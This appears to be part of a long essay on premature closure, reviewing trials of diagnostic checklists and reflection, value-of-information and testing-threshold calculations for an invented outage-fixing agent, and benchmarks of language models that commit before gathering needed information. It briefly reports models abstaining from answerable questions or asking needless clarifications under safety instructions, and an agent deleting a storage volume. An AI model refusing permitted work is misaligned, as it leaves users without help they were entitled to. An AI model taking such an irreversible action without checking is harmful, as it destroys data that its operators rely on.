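The University of Iowa ran a randomized trial with real patients, registered as NCT01868659. *Diagnostic Time-Out*, the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a two-minute pause after the history and physical examination, in which the doctor reviews a checklist of diagnoses for the patient's complaint. The trial therefore tested the pause and the checklist together.

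The trial included 14 physicians and 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. Seven of the physicians read the checklist aloud, usually in front of the patient, which took 80 seconds on average. A month later, the researchers used medical records and phone calls to find out whether each diagnosis was right. The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with the checklist and 17.8% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The trial was a pilot and far too small to detect a fall from 20% to 10%, which the researchers calculated would have required about 230 patients in each group.

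The apparent improvement is further in doubt because reading the checklist led to a corrected diagnosis in only one of 53 patients, while a difference of 6.6 percentage points would amount to three or four. The rest of the difference must come from chance, from other differences between the groups, or from physicians thinking harder because they knew that a checklist was coming. The one patient had swollen legs, which the physician had blamed on kidney failure. After seeing medication on the checklist, the physician stopped two drugs, and the swelling went away. Physicians with the checklist considered 6.5 diagnoses on average, compared with 3.4 for the others. No physician abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the checklist, and it led to extra testing in only one patient.

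Experiments with simulated patients can be larger, and every doctor sees the same cases. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 British family doctors to diagnose nine simulated patients online. The doctors read some background and the reason for the visit, then asked for any further information they wanted. One group received no help. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third group gave a diagnosis, then saw the diagnoses their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions and change their answer.

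The doctors who received no suggestions were right in 63% of cases. Those who saw suggestions early were right in 69%, a statistically significant improvement. Those who saw them late were right in 65%, which was not significantly different from receiving none.

This is roughly what we would expect if doctors become attached to their first diagnosis. But the experiment doesn't establish that early suggestions are better than late ones, because the researchers compared each kind of help only with no help, the confidence intervals for early and late suggestions overlap, and the two lists differed. The cases probably also favored suggestions, because in every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, and the early list always included the right answer.

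In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a checklist leaves out the right diagnosis. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing freely from 30 tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students had the same instructions plus a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for half of their cases, and were warned that the list might be incomplete.

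| | No help | Told to write down alternatives | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Tests ordered, out of 30 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Minutes per case | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |
| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |

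When the list included the right diagnosis, accuracy was 26 percentage points higher than with no help. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than with no help, though that difference was not statistically significant. Telling students to write down alternatives made little difference.

The second row of the table suggests why. Students whose list contained the right diagnosis wrote it down in 20 more cases per 100 than students who had to think of alternatives themselves, and they diagnosed 22 more correctly. The list could therefore have helped almost entirely by reminding students of a disease they would otherwise not have considered.

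Kämmer and colleagues point out that no practical list can include every relevant diagnosis, and they think this calls the overall benefit into question. Their own figures suggest a more favorable view. If a list contains the right diagnosis for a share *p* of patients, the expected accuracy is:

0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*)

This exceeds the control group's 0.49 once *p* is above about 0.19, and a sensible list for a common complaint should easily exceed that. But a list can hurt patients whose disease it omits, and these will tend to be patients with rare diseases, whom doctors are already likely to misdiagnose. When the list omitted the right answer, the students were about nine points more confident than the control group, although they were no more accurate. A doctor who has checked 17 possibilities may likewise feel thorough and stop looking.

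### Reflection on findings already in hand

Kuhn and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, deliberate reflection improved diagnostic accuracy, particularly in complex cases and in situations designed to mislead, such as when a patient behaved disruptively or resembled one the doctor had just seen. Lambe and colleagues systematically reviewed ways to improve diagnostic reasoning and found that reflection was the most consistently successful, with positive results in five studies. Mamede, who helped develop the procedure, co-wrote four of those studies.

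By contrast, Lambe's own experiment, reported in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), found no benefit from reflection. In it, 186 students diagnosed four written cases. One group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The others worked through a reflection table and were asked for either two or six alternatives. The first group was right 47% of the time, compared with 42% for the students asked for two alternatives and 41% for those asked for six. These differences were not statistically significant.

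The students who reflected had the right diagnosis somewhere in their table in about 70% of cases, but often failed to choose it. Letting people name several diagnoses instead of one inevitably raises that figure somewhat. The students changed their initial diagnosis in 70 cases, correcting an error in 30 and abandoning a correct answer in 40, so as a group they would have done slightly better to keep their initial diagnoses.

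*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports a more encouraging result. Sixty-one final-year students in Brazil saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and had 30 seconds to give an initial diagnosis for each. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing features for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other group spent the same time on a word puzzle. Afterwards, the students who had reflected were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the others.

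That 11-point difference overstates the effect. The reflection group was about five points ahead on its initial diagnoses, and the researchers assigned whole teaching groups to each condition rather than randomizing individual students. A fairer measure is the change from the initial to the final diagnosis. The reflection group improved by 3.8 points, and the puzzle group got 2.1 points worse. The difference between these changes, about six points, was still statistically significant.

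Reflection corrected some of the students' mistakes but did not make them noticeably better at judging how accurate they were. Those who reflected were overconfident by 15 points on average and the others by 20, which was not a significant difference. On the six harder photographs, the students who reflected were right 23% of the time but were 59% confident on average.

The two experiments may have produced different results because participants in one had more left to notice after their first answer. Costa Filho and colleagues allowed only 30 seconds for that answer, whereas the students in the Lambe experiment had up to 15 minutes for each case. Lambe and colleagues suggest that their students' first impressions may already have come from careful thought, because students tend to reason analytically. They also note that their cases were difficult but not complex.

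Knowing the procedure isn't enough to make doctors use it. Kuhn and colleagues had 28 residents study three worked examples of deliberate reflection and then explain the method on video, while another 28 only diagnosed cases. Most of the explanations that the researchers could analyze were accurate. One to three weeks later, all the residents talked through four new cases without instructions to reflect. Alternatives and evidence against the current diagnosis made up 31% of the ideas voiced by the trained residents and 29% of those voiced by the others. Diagnostic accuracy was 0.59 for the trained residents and 0.51 for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment found no sign that reflection had become a habit, though with so few residents and cases it could have missed a modest benefit.

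### The pause, the added hypotheses or new data

Pausing alone does not seem to help doctors much. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which residents who were encouraged to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. In another study, emergency doctors and residents did no better when they worked slowly and without interruptions. A slow-down strategy also brought no improvement in a randomized trial that used cases designed to induce bias.

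In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) timed 117 residents as they diagnosed eight written cases. The residents spent an average of 115 seconds on cases they diagnosed correctly and 129 seconds on cases they got wrong. The researchers compared each resident's correct answers with the same resident's errors, so the difference can't simply be due to better doctors being faster.

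The residents chose their own pace and probably spent longer on cases they found hard, so the results don't show that working faster would make anyone more accurate. The experiment also tried to mislead them by first showing them similar cases with different diagnoses, but this had no significant effect, so the results are little help in understanding errors caused by bias. They do show that a quick diagnosis is a poor reason to call a time-out. Confidence was a slightly better guide in this experiment, averaging about 12 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Yet residents wanted to look something up almost as often when they were right (59% of cases) as when they were wrong (68%).

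Adding hypotheses has better support, provided that they include the right one. This fits the argument that missing knowledge causes many diagnostic errors, since a list supplies a little of that knowledge when the doctor needs it. But the students in the Lambe experiment often named the right diagnosis and then rejected it. A list can remind a doctor to consider cirrhosis, but it doesn't explain how to tell it from cancer. Comparing the findings for and against each diagnosis should help with that, and the skin experiment suggests that it sometimes does, at least when the doctor can interpret the findings.

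There is least evidence on whether these interventions lead doctors to seek new information. Participants in the reflection experiments had all the information from the beginning, so they could only reconsider it. The two larger checklist experiments let participants request more information, but neither found that suggestions changed how much they requested. Kostopoulou and colleagues report the number of requests and the time taken, so the doctors who saw suggestions may still have asked different questions. Kämmer and colleagues also checked whether the tests were relevant to the case and found no difference. However, their students were already ordering more than 20 of the 30 tests, with no penalty beyond the few seconds each test took, so there was little room for a checklist to make them more thorough.

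These experiments show that people can improve without gathering more information, but they don't show that more information wouldn't help. In the hospital pilots, time-outs led to new tests and further questions, but nobody checked whether the resulting diagnoses were more accurate than those given to similar patients whose doctors had not paused. Khan and colleagues note that hospitals' broader efforts to improve diagnosis are only beginning to be evaluated systematically. None of these trials has shown that patients live longer or recover better because their doctor took a time-out, read a checklist or filled in a reflection table.

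## When another piece of evidence is worth its cost

Time-outs led some doctors to order more tests, but nobody established which of those tests were worth ordering. Before ordering a test, a doctor or an agent can use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to compare the average loss from acting now with the average loss from getting the result first. In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron pose the same problem for language models, which must decide when to "stop asking and start acting".

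### An outage with two possible causes

In an invented example, a website has gone down and an agent has to get it running again. Its differential contains a faulty software release, with a probability of 0.8, and a corrupt database, with a probability of 0.2. The agent can roll back the release, which restores the previous version of the software, or escalate to a human engineer. Rolling back loses nothing if the release is to blame, but loses 50 (in, say, thousands of dollars) if the database is corrupt, because the old software will damage the data further. Escalating always loses 8, for the engineer's time and the longer outage.

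An agent that has to act at once should escalate, even though the release is the more likely cause. Rolling back has an expected loss (the average over the two causes, weighted by their probabilities) of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10, while escalating has a loss of 8.

Suppose the agent can run one check, which costs 1 and identifies the cause correctly 90% of the time, whichever cause it is. The odds form of Bayes' rule, used earlier for the lawyer with abdominal pain, gives the agent's belief after each result. The odds of corruption start at 1 to 4. A result that points to corruption is nine times as likely when the database is corrupt as when it is not (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine. A result that points to the release divides them by nine.

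- The check points to corruption 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). The odds become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The agent escalates and loses 8.
- The check points to the release the other 74% of the time. The odds become 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%. The agent rolls back, with an expected loss of 1.35.

The weighted average of the two is 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 1.35 = 3.08. Adding the cost of the check gives 4.08, about half of what the agent would lose by acting at once.

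All of this benefit comes from cases where the check points to the release, because the agent can then fix the problem itself without disturbing the engineer. If the check points to corruption, the agent escalates, as it would have done without the check.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome of a decision from learning something before deciding. Write *b* for the agent's belief, a list of probabilities *b*(*h*) for each hypothesis *h* that add up to 1. The expected loss of the best available action is

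*L*(*b*) = the minimum over actions *a* of Σ *b*(*h*) × loss(*a*, *h*)

If a check can have several results *y*, and *b*′ is the belief after seeing one of them, then

value of information = *L*(*b*) − Σ *P*(*y*) × *L*(*b*′)

In the outage, this is 8 − 3.08 = 4.92. The check itself adds a loss of 1, so its net value is 3.92. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formulas for a language model deciding whether to question its user, with gains in place of losses. The agent calculates the net value of each possible question, asks the one with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

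A check that uses no time, money or other resources cannot have negative expected value, because the agent can always ignore what it finds and do what it was going to do. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this well-known result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and state its conditions. The agent must update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action given those beliefs. An agent that would do the same thing whatever it learned gains nothing. The check must also change nothing except the agent's knowledge, a condition that fails if a database deteriorates while the agent is looking at it.

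### Testing and treatment thresholds

Medicine has a version of this calculation. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat, or run a test and act on the result. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth running only when the probability falls between the two.

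Both depend on the treatment threshold, the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the National Academies, gives it as

treatment threshold = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

where *C* is the cost of treating someone who does not have the disease and *B* is the benefit of treating someone who does. A safe and effective treatment has a low threshold. The chapter reports that many physicians would give blood thinners for a suspected clot in the lung at a probability of only 5% to 10%, if the patient was allergic to the dye used in the definitive test.

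In the outage, corruption corresponds to the disease and escalation to the treatment. Escalating needlessly loses 8. Escalating when the database is corrupt loses 8 instead of 50, which saves 42. The treatment threshold is therefore 8 / (8 + 42) = 16%.

To find the other two thresholds, let *p* be the probability of corruption. If the agent runs the check and acts on the result, it pays 1 for the check, pays 8 whenever the check points to corruption, and loses 50 whenever the check misses real corruption:

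1 + 8 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) + 50 × 0.1*p* = 1.8 + 11.4*p*

Rolling back at once loses 50*p* on average, which equals the average loss from checking first when *p* is about 4.7%. Escalating at once loses 8, which equals the average loss from checking first when *p* is about 54.4%. So the agent should roll back without checking when *p* is below 4.7%, escalate without checking when *p* is above 54.4%, and check in between.

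These thresholds show why a single level of confidence makes a poor stopping rule. An agent that is 94% sure the release is to blame should still run the check, because a 6% chance of corruption is above the lower threshold. An agent that puts the chance of corruption at 60% is much less sure of the cause, but it should escalate without checking. When to stop also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared a guessing game about animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. The penalty for each question was the same in both. On the medical task, their agent kept asking questions for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

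### Why bits and usefulness differ

Many systems choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*h*) × log₂ *b*(*h*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone tosses it, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. Expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy that a question or check will bring:

expected information gain = *H*(*b*) − Σ *P*(*y*) × *H*(*b*′)

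Information gain has the same form as the value of information, with entropy in place of expected loss. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it is the special case in which the agent's only aim is to reduce its uncertainty about the answer. An agent with a website to fix has other aims, so the two measures can give different results. The table shows both measures for the outage at different starting probabilities of corruption.

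| Probability of corruption | Information gain, in bits | Expected loss, acting at once | Expected loss, checking first | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 16% | 0.31 | 8.00 | 3.62 | 4.38 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 8.00 | 4.08 | 3.92 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 8.00 | 7.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 8.00 | 8.64 | −0.64 |
| 70% | 0.46 | 8.00 | 9.00 | −1.00 |

The check is well worth running when the probability of corruption is 20%, but it is worth nothing at 70%, even though it yields more information there (0.46 bits rather than 0.36). At 70%, a result that points to the release only lowers the probability of corruption to 21%, which is still above the treatment threshold of 16%. The agent escalates whatever the result, so running the check wastes 1 unit.

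The check is most informative at 50%, where the agent knows least about the cause, but most valuable at 16%, where the agent is fairly confident about the cause yet has no preference between the two actions.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* includes a medical example similar to the outage at 70%. A man whose chest pain is typical of heart disease has a 90% chance of having narrowed coronary arteries. An abnormal exercise test would raise that to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would start medication at a probability well below 76%, so the test would not affect whether they treat him.

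Many medical tests give a reading on a scale, and someone has to decide where "abnormal" begins. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained that the best cutoff depends on whether the physician cares about health, money or the information content of the test.

The difference also appears when language models choose the questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built two versions of an assistant for ambiguous questions. One chose clarifying questions to improve its answer and the other to reduce uncertainty, measured in bits, and each could ask more as its budget grew. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the first version reached its best score, 0.553 out of 1, after 5.6 questions on average. The second scored 0.540 after 5.3 questions and 0.536 after 9.1. The differences in score are small, but the second version's additional questions did not improve its answers.

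### Decisive evidence

Evidence is decisive when its possible results would lead to different actions. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* makes this a basic principle of ordering tests. A doctor should order one only if thinking ahead shows that the result could change how they manage the patient. Newman-Toker's objection to the head CT in the vasculitis case is based on the same principle.

Whether evidence is decisive depends on what the agent already believes and what it can do. In the outage, the same check is decisive at 20% but not at 70%. If the engineer were unavailable and rolling back were the only option, the check would not be decisive at any probability.

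Evidence can change an agent's action and still not be worth its cost. The check could change the action whenever the probability of corruption is between about 2.1% and 63.2%, but it is worth its cost only between 4.7% and 54.4%. At 60%, a reassuring result would justify rolling back, but such results are too rare, and too often wrong, for the check to be worthwhile.

Evidence can also be decisive without changing what the agent does. If the agent at 20% runs the check and it points to corruption, the agent does what it would have done without checking. The check still wasn't a waste, because the agent could not have known the result in advance.

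An important fact may not be decisive at all. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, used a program that computes optimal plans to work out which missing facts would change the best plan. One of their tasks is to choose the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. With the correct prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. If the agent did not know the true price of glucose syrup, it would expect $3,250. But the best blend is the same at either price, so asking about it cannot improve the decision. The price of maltose does change the best blend. An agent that asks about whatever affects profit would ask about both. (When Tang and colleagues tested language models, the models uncovered the facts that mattered only slightly more often than similar-sounding facts that did not.)

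An answer can change what an agent is allowed to do without telling it anything new about the cause. For example, an agent that is certain the release is at fault may still need to ask whether it has permission to roll it back. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore treats authorization separately from belief. It concludes that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of any later action.

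### What the calculation leaves out

The outage example assumes that one of the two listed causes is correct. If the real cause is an expired security certificate, the check can still only point to the release or the database, and the agent will become more confident in one of two wrong explanations. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because it only shifts probability among hypotheses already on the list. Doctors have the same problem when the correct diagnosis never occurs to them, as happened in most of the errors in the Swiss hospital study.

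The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built for ambiguous questions considers five possible meanings at a time, all proposed by a language model. If the right meaning is missing, the value the assistant computes for each question will be wrong. An agent could reserve some probability for "something else", which would at least stop it from becoming certain. But to update that probability, it would have to estimate how likely each result would be if the cause were one it has not thought of.

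The calculation also depends on how accurate the check is. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of CT scans for detecting the spread of lung cancer within the chest. The share of real cases that the scan found ranged from 29% to 95% across the studies. A doctor could find the scan well worth ordering or useless, depending on which study they relied on.

Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* argues that Pauker and Kassirer's model recommends too little testing because it treats each result as a simple yes or no. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. In the outage at 70%, a result nine times as common with a faulty release as with a corrupt database is not reassuring enough to justify rolling back, but one 13 times as common would be. If the check reported how many damaged records it found,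 some counts might be that reassuring, and the check would then have some value at 70%.

**Looking one step ahead.** The formulas above value a single check, followed by an action. This can undervalue a check that only becomes useful in combination with another. Take the outage at 70% again, and let the agent run a second check with the same cost and accuracy. If the first check points to the release, the probability of corruption falls to 21%. That is not low enough to roll back, but it is within the range where another check pays, and the expected loss from there is 4.15. The first result will be reassuring 34% of the time, so the plan loses

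1 + 0.34 × 4.15 + 0.66 × 8 = 7.69

This is slightly better than losing 8 by escalating at once. An agent that values each check as if it had to act right afterwards would never find this plan, because the first check alone cannot change its action.

The plan works only if the two checks make independent errors. If both rely on the same faulty log, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, researchers seldom test the independence assumption for sequences of medical tests.

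Tang and colleagues found the same problem in a task about planning shared rides. They measured the harm from not knowing a fact on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (a useless plan). A 25-minute limit on each ride scored 0 for an agent that knew only the written records, but 0.141 for one that already knew the other missing facts. The reverse happened with the time by which one vehicle had to be back, which scored 0.353 on its own but only 0.007 once the agent knew everything else. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks only one step ahead. Looking further quickly takes much more computation, because the agent has to consider every sequence of questions and answers.

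**Actions that cannot be undone.** In principle, the loss figures already account for irreversible mistakes. If a wrong rollback lost 5,000 instead of 50, checking would be worthwhile even if the probability of corruption were only 0.04%, so an agent that was 99.9% sure of the cause would still need to check. Above about 1.2%, it should escalate without checking, because a check that is wrong one time in ten is too unreliable when the loss is that large. For an agent about to delete a storage volume, as at PocketOS, the right response to a small doubt may be a better check or a human decision.

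The numbers are hard to choose. Someone has to think of the worst outcome and estimate how bad it would be before the agent acts. A simple calculation also ignores what the agent could learn by acting. If a user can easily correct a wrong answer, answering is also a way to find out what the user wanted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included this in their calculation, and their assistant asked fewer questions when corrections were possible. An agent that has destroyed the only copy of a database may learn that it was wrong, but it can no longer use that information.

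Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question an agent asks a person, which they describe as a simplification. A tenth question in an hour probably annoys an engineer more than the first, and a call at three in the morning is more disruptive than a message at noon. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead base the cost on how many words the user has to read and write beyond a set budget. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, judge a search agent by its success minus a cost for each action. In all these schemes, the designer's choice of cost partly determines what counts as stopping too early. If the check in the outage had a cost of 6 instead of 1, it would never be worth running, so an agent would be right to skip it.

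People's answers may also be incomplete. When an agent in the study by Tang and colleagues proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from a typical simulated user played by a language model. An agent that expects a complete answer to every question will overestimate how useful its questions are.

### Following the rule with the wrong beliefs

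The most serious weakness is that the rule takes the agent's probabilities as given. If the database is corrupt in 20% of outages like this one but the agent puts the probability at 3%, rolling back appears to lose 1.5 on average, compared with 2.14 for checking first. The agent therefore follows the rule and rolls back without checking, and its real average loss is 10.

If the agent had run the check, it would have lost only 4.08 on average, even with its mistaken starting belief. A result pointing to corruption would have raised its estimate from 3% to 22%, enough to make it escalate. The agent skipped a check that would have corrected its error, because that error made the check look like a waste. This is premature closure, even though the agent followed the rule. The doctors in the earlier experiments seem to have done the same when they felt certain and asked for fewer findings.

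An agent can therefore close too early in two ways. It can act against its own beliefs by committing while it still considers several answers possible, or it can act consistently with wrong beliefs. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of language models playing a game with hidden information, makes the same distinction and notes that a model can have either fault without the other.

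In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both faults by training small image-processing models to look for hidden answers. In one task, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time until it is ready to answer. Before each action, it writes down which answers it still considers possible. The simulator can compute exactly which answers the evidence allows, so the researchers could compare the evidence, the stated belief and the action at every step.

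Before training, the models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possibilities, so they were acting against their own beliefs. Training rewarded them for continuing while the evidence left several answers open and for answering once it did not. This reduced the range to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The share of all answers that came too early fell from between 76% and 87% to between 44% and 46%. Training did not consistently make the models' beliefs more accurate, and most of the remaining early answers must have come from beliefs that were too narrow. For example, a model would write that only cup 4 was possible when the object could also have been under cup 2, and then answer "cup 4".

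Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, also found that a model could apply the rule more easily than it could supply the right probabilities. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could look inside a box, which reduced the value of the prize, or choose one and finish. It followed the best strategy 94% of the time when the instructions included the correct probability for each box, and 23% of the time when they didn't.

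Outside such puzzles, the agent usually has to estimate the probabilities itself. Ding and colleagues asked the same model how confident it was that it could answer factual questions without searching. On average, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points. Since it answered only 23% of the questions correctly without a search, most of that gap must have been overconfidence. Adjusting its confidence to match past results cut the gap to about 3 points. But when the model used the adjusted figures to decide whether to search, its score, which combined accuracy with a penalty for searching, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

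Wrong estimates can also make an agent ask too many questions. In one experiment by Dong and colleagues, the agent that calculated the value of each question did better than every alternative when the penalty for asking was small. When the penalty was 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated the value of the answers.

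An agent could try to avoid estimating how likely each cause is. Tang and colleagues score missing facts by "minimax regret", which means choosing the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best plan is smallest. In the outage, rolling back at once could lose 42 more than the best action, and escalating at once could lose 8 more. Checking first and following the result loses at most 5.2 more on average, whichever cause is the real one, so this method favors the check. But because the method ignores how likely each cause is, it would favor the check just as strongly if the chance of corruption were one in a million.

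## Where language models and agents commit too early

The calculations in the previous section apply to an agent that already knows what information it could gather, but real tasks rarely specify this. A model has to notice that something is missing, explore enough to find it, stay ready to drop its first explanation, and check every part of its answer before it finishes. Researchers have documented failures at each step, although some of their experiments measure something broader than premature closure.

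### Not noticing that information is missing

Handler and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3 between November 2025 and April 2026. Their multiple-choice test used 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from medical schools across Africa. Half of the questions in each set had no right answer among the options, and the models could abstain.

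They also collected free-text replies to 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria, and to 191 adversarial queries that physicians had designed to draw models into unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model committed when it should not have, first with ordinary instructions and then with added safety instructions. The two multiple-choice columns cover only the questions without a right answer.

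| Model | HealthBench | Adversarial queries | MedQA | AfriMed-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% |
| Grok 3 | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% |

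Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models at abstaining but the least likely to go along with an adversarial query. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at abstaining but the second worst on HealthBench. These differences in ranking suggest that the four columns don't all measure a single tendency to commit too early. The multiple-choice columns measure only abstention, so they are a poor guide to whether a model would ask for the information it needs.

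The HealthBench column combines several kinds of conversation. In 181 of them, physicians had judged that the model needed more context but saw no obvious danger. The models answered these too soon 81% of the time on average, from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. In another 180, context was missing and the situation might have been urgent. The models answered too soon in 19% of these on average, with a range from 5% to 36%. The 181 low-risk conversations make up about a fifth of the HealthBench conversations but account for more than half of the errors.

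Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing context when a case looks harmless. Different scoring rules complicate this comparison. A reply to a low-risk question counted as premature if it answered without seeking clarification, while a reply to an urgent question counted as premature if it gave advice without appropriately escalating the case. A model that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital can pass the urgent test without noticing that any information is missing. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence that the models recognized danger but weak evidence that they recognized missing information.

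The ordinary instructions may also have raised the error rate. They called for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which could make a model less likely to reply to a patient with a question.

The safety instructions for the multiple-choice test told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident, on the grounds that "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The average error rate fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also began to abstain from questions it could have answered.

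For the free-text replies, the safety instructions told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked the information for specific advice. They did not tell it to ask the patient questions. Errors fell by 4 to 8 percentage points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 on the adversarial queries, but every model still gave in to more than half of them. When a conversation already contained enough context, the models unnecessarily asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of cases with either set of instructions.

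In the earlier example of the patient with hand tremors, the safety instructions raised the score of Grok 3's reply from 0.08 to 0.75. The new reply put more emphasis on seeing a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care. This advice is safer, but it mostly leaves someone else to find the missing context. Other models assigned the scores. The main judge, GPT-5.4, also had the lowest error rate on HealthBench. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed fairly well with GPT-5.4's scores.

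An agent that can search and consult its user has more ways to get missing information. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mainly in Chinese, containing 463 deliberate ambiguities. For example, a description might fit several people, or a ranking might depend on a criterion the user had not stated. At each step, the agent could search the web, ask a simulated user or answer.

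The best of the 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when given no warning about ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 39.8%. When the researchers gave five models unambiguous questions, accuracy rose by 27 to 40 percentage points. Doubao asked an average of 0.84 clarifying questions per task, although each task had about 2.2 ambiguities. Part of this shortfall may come from runs that went wrong before reaching the later ambiguities.

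Tao and colleagues then compared what the agents did when they met an ambiguity. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past it 93.4% of the time, on average across nine models. Those that guessed after little searching succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing succeeded 51.9% of the time. Asking worked so often partly because the simulated user held a clue that would resolve the ambiguity. The agents may also have searched most when the ambiguity was hardest, so the extra searching did not necessarily lower their success rate.

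But the comparison shows why counting searches is a poor way to measure information seeking. If an agent doesn't know what the user meant, a single question to the user can settle it, while another search helps little, however many pages it returns.

Reminding the agents to look out for ambiguity increased average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, a much smaller gain than removing the ambiguity produced. Recognizing when to ask and asking well seem to be different skills. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about 15 questions in the entire test, but nearly all of them were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked far more often, but its questions were less likely to resolve the ambiguity.

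### Acting without exploring

An agent in an unfamiliar environment often can't list what information it is missing until it has looked around. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature exploitation" for acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the environment. The researchers put five models in three text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. Each model could explore for up to 100 steps, with no task to complete. The researchers had listed the important places, objects and possible actions in each world, and measured the share each model discovered.

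They then gave each model's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and checked whether it did better on tasks in that world.

| Model that explored | Share of the list discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

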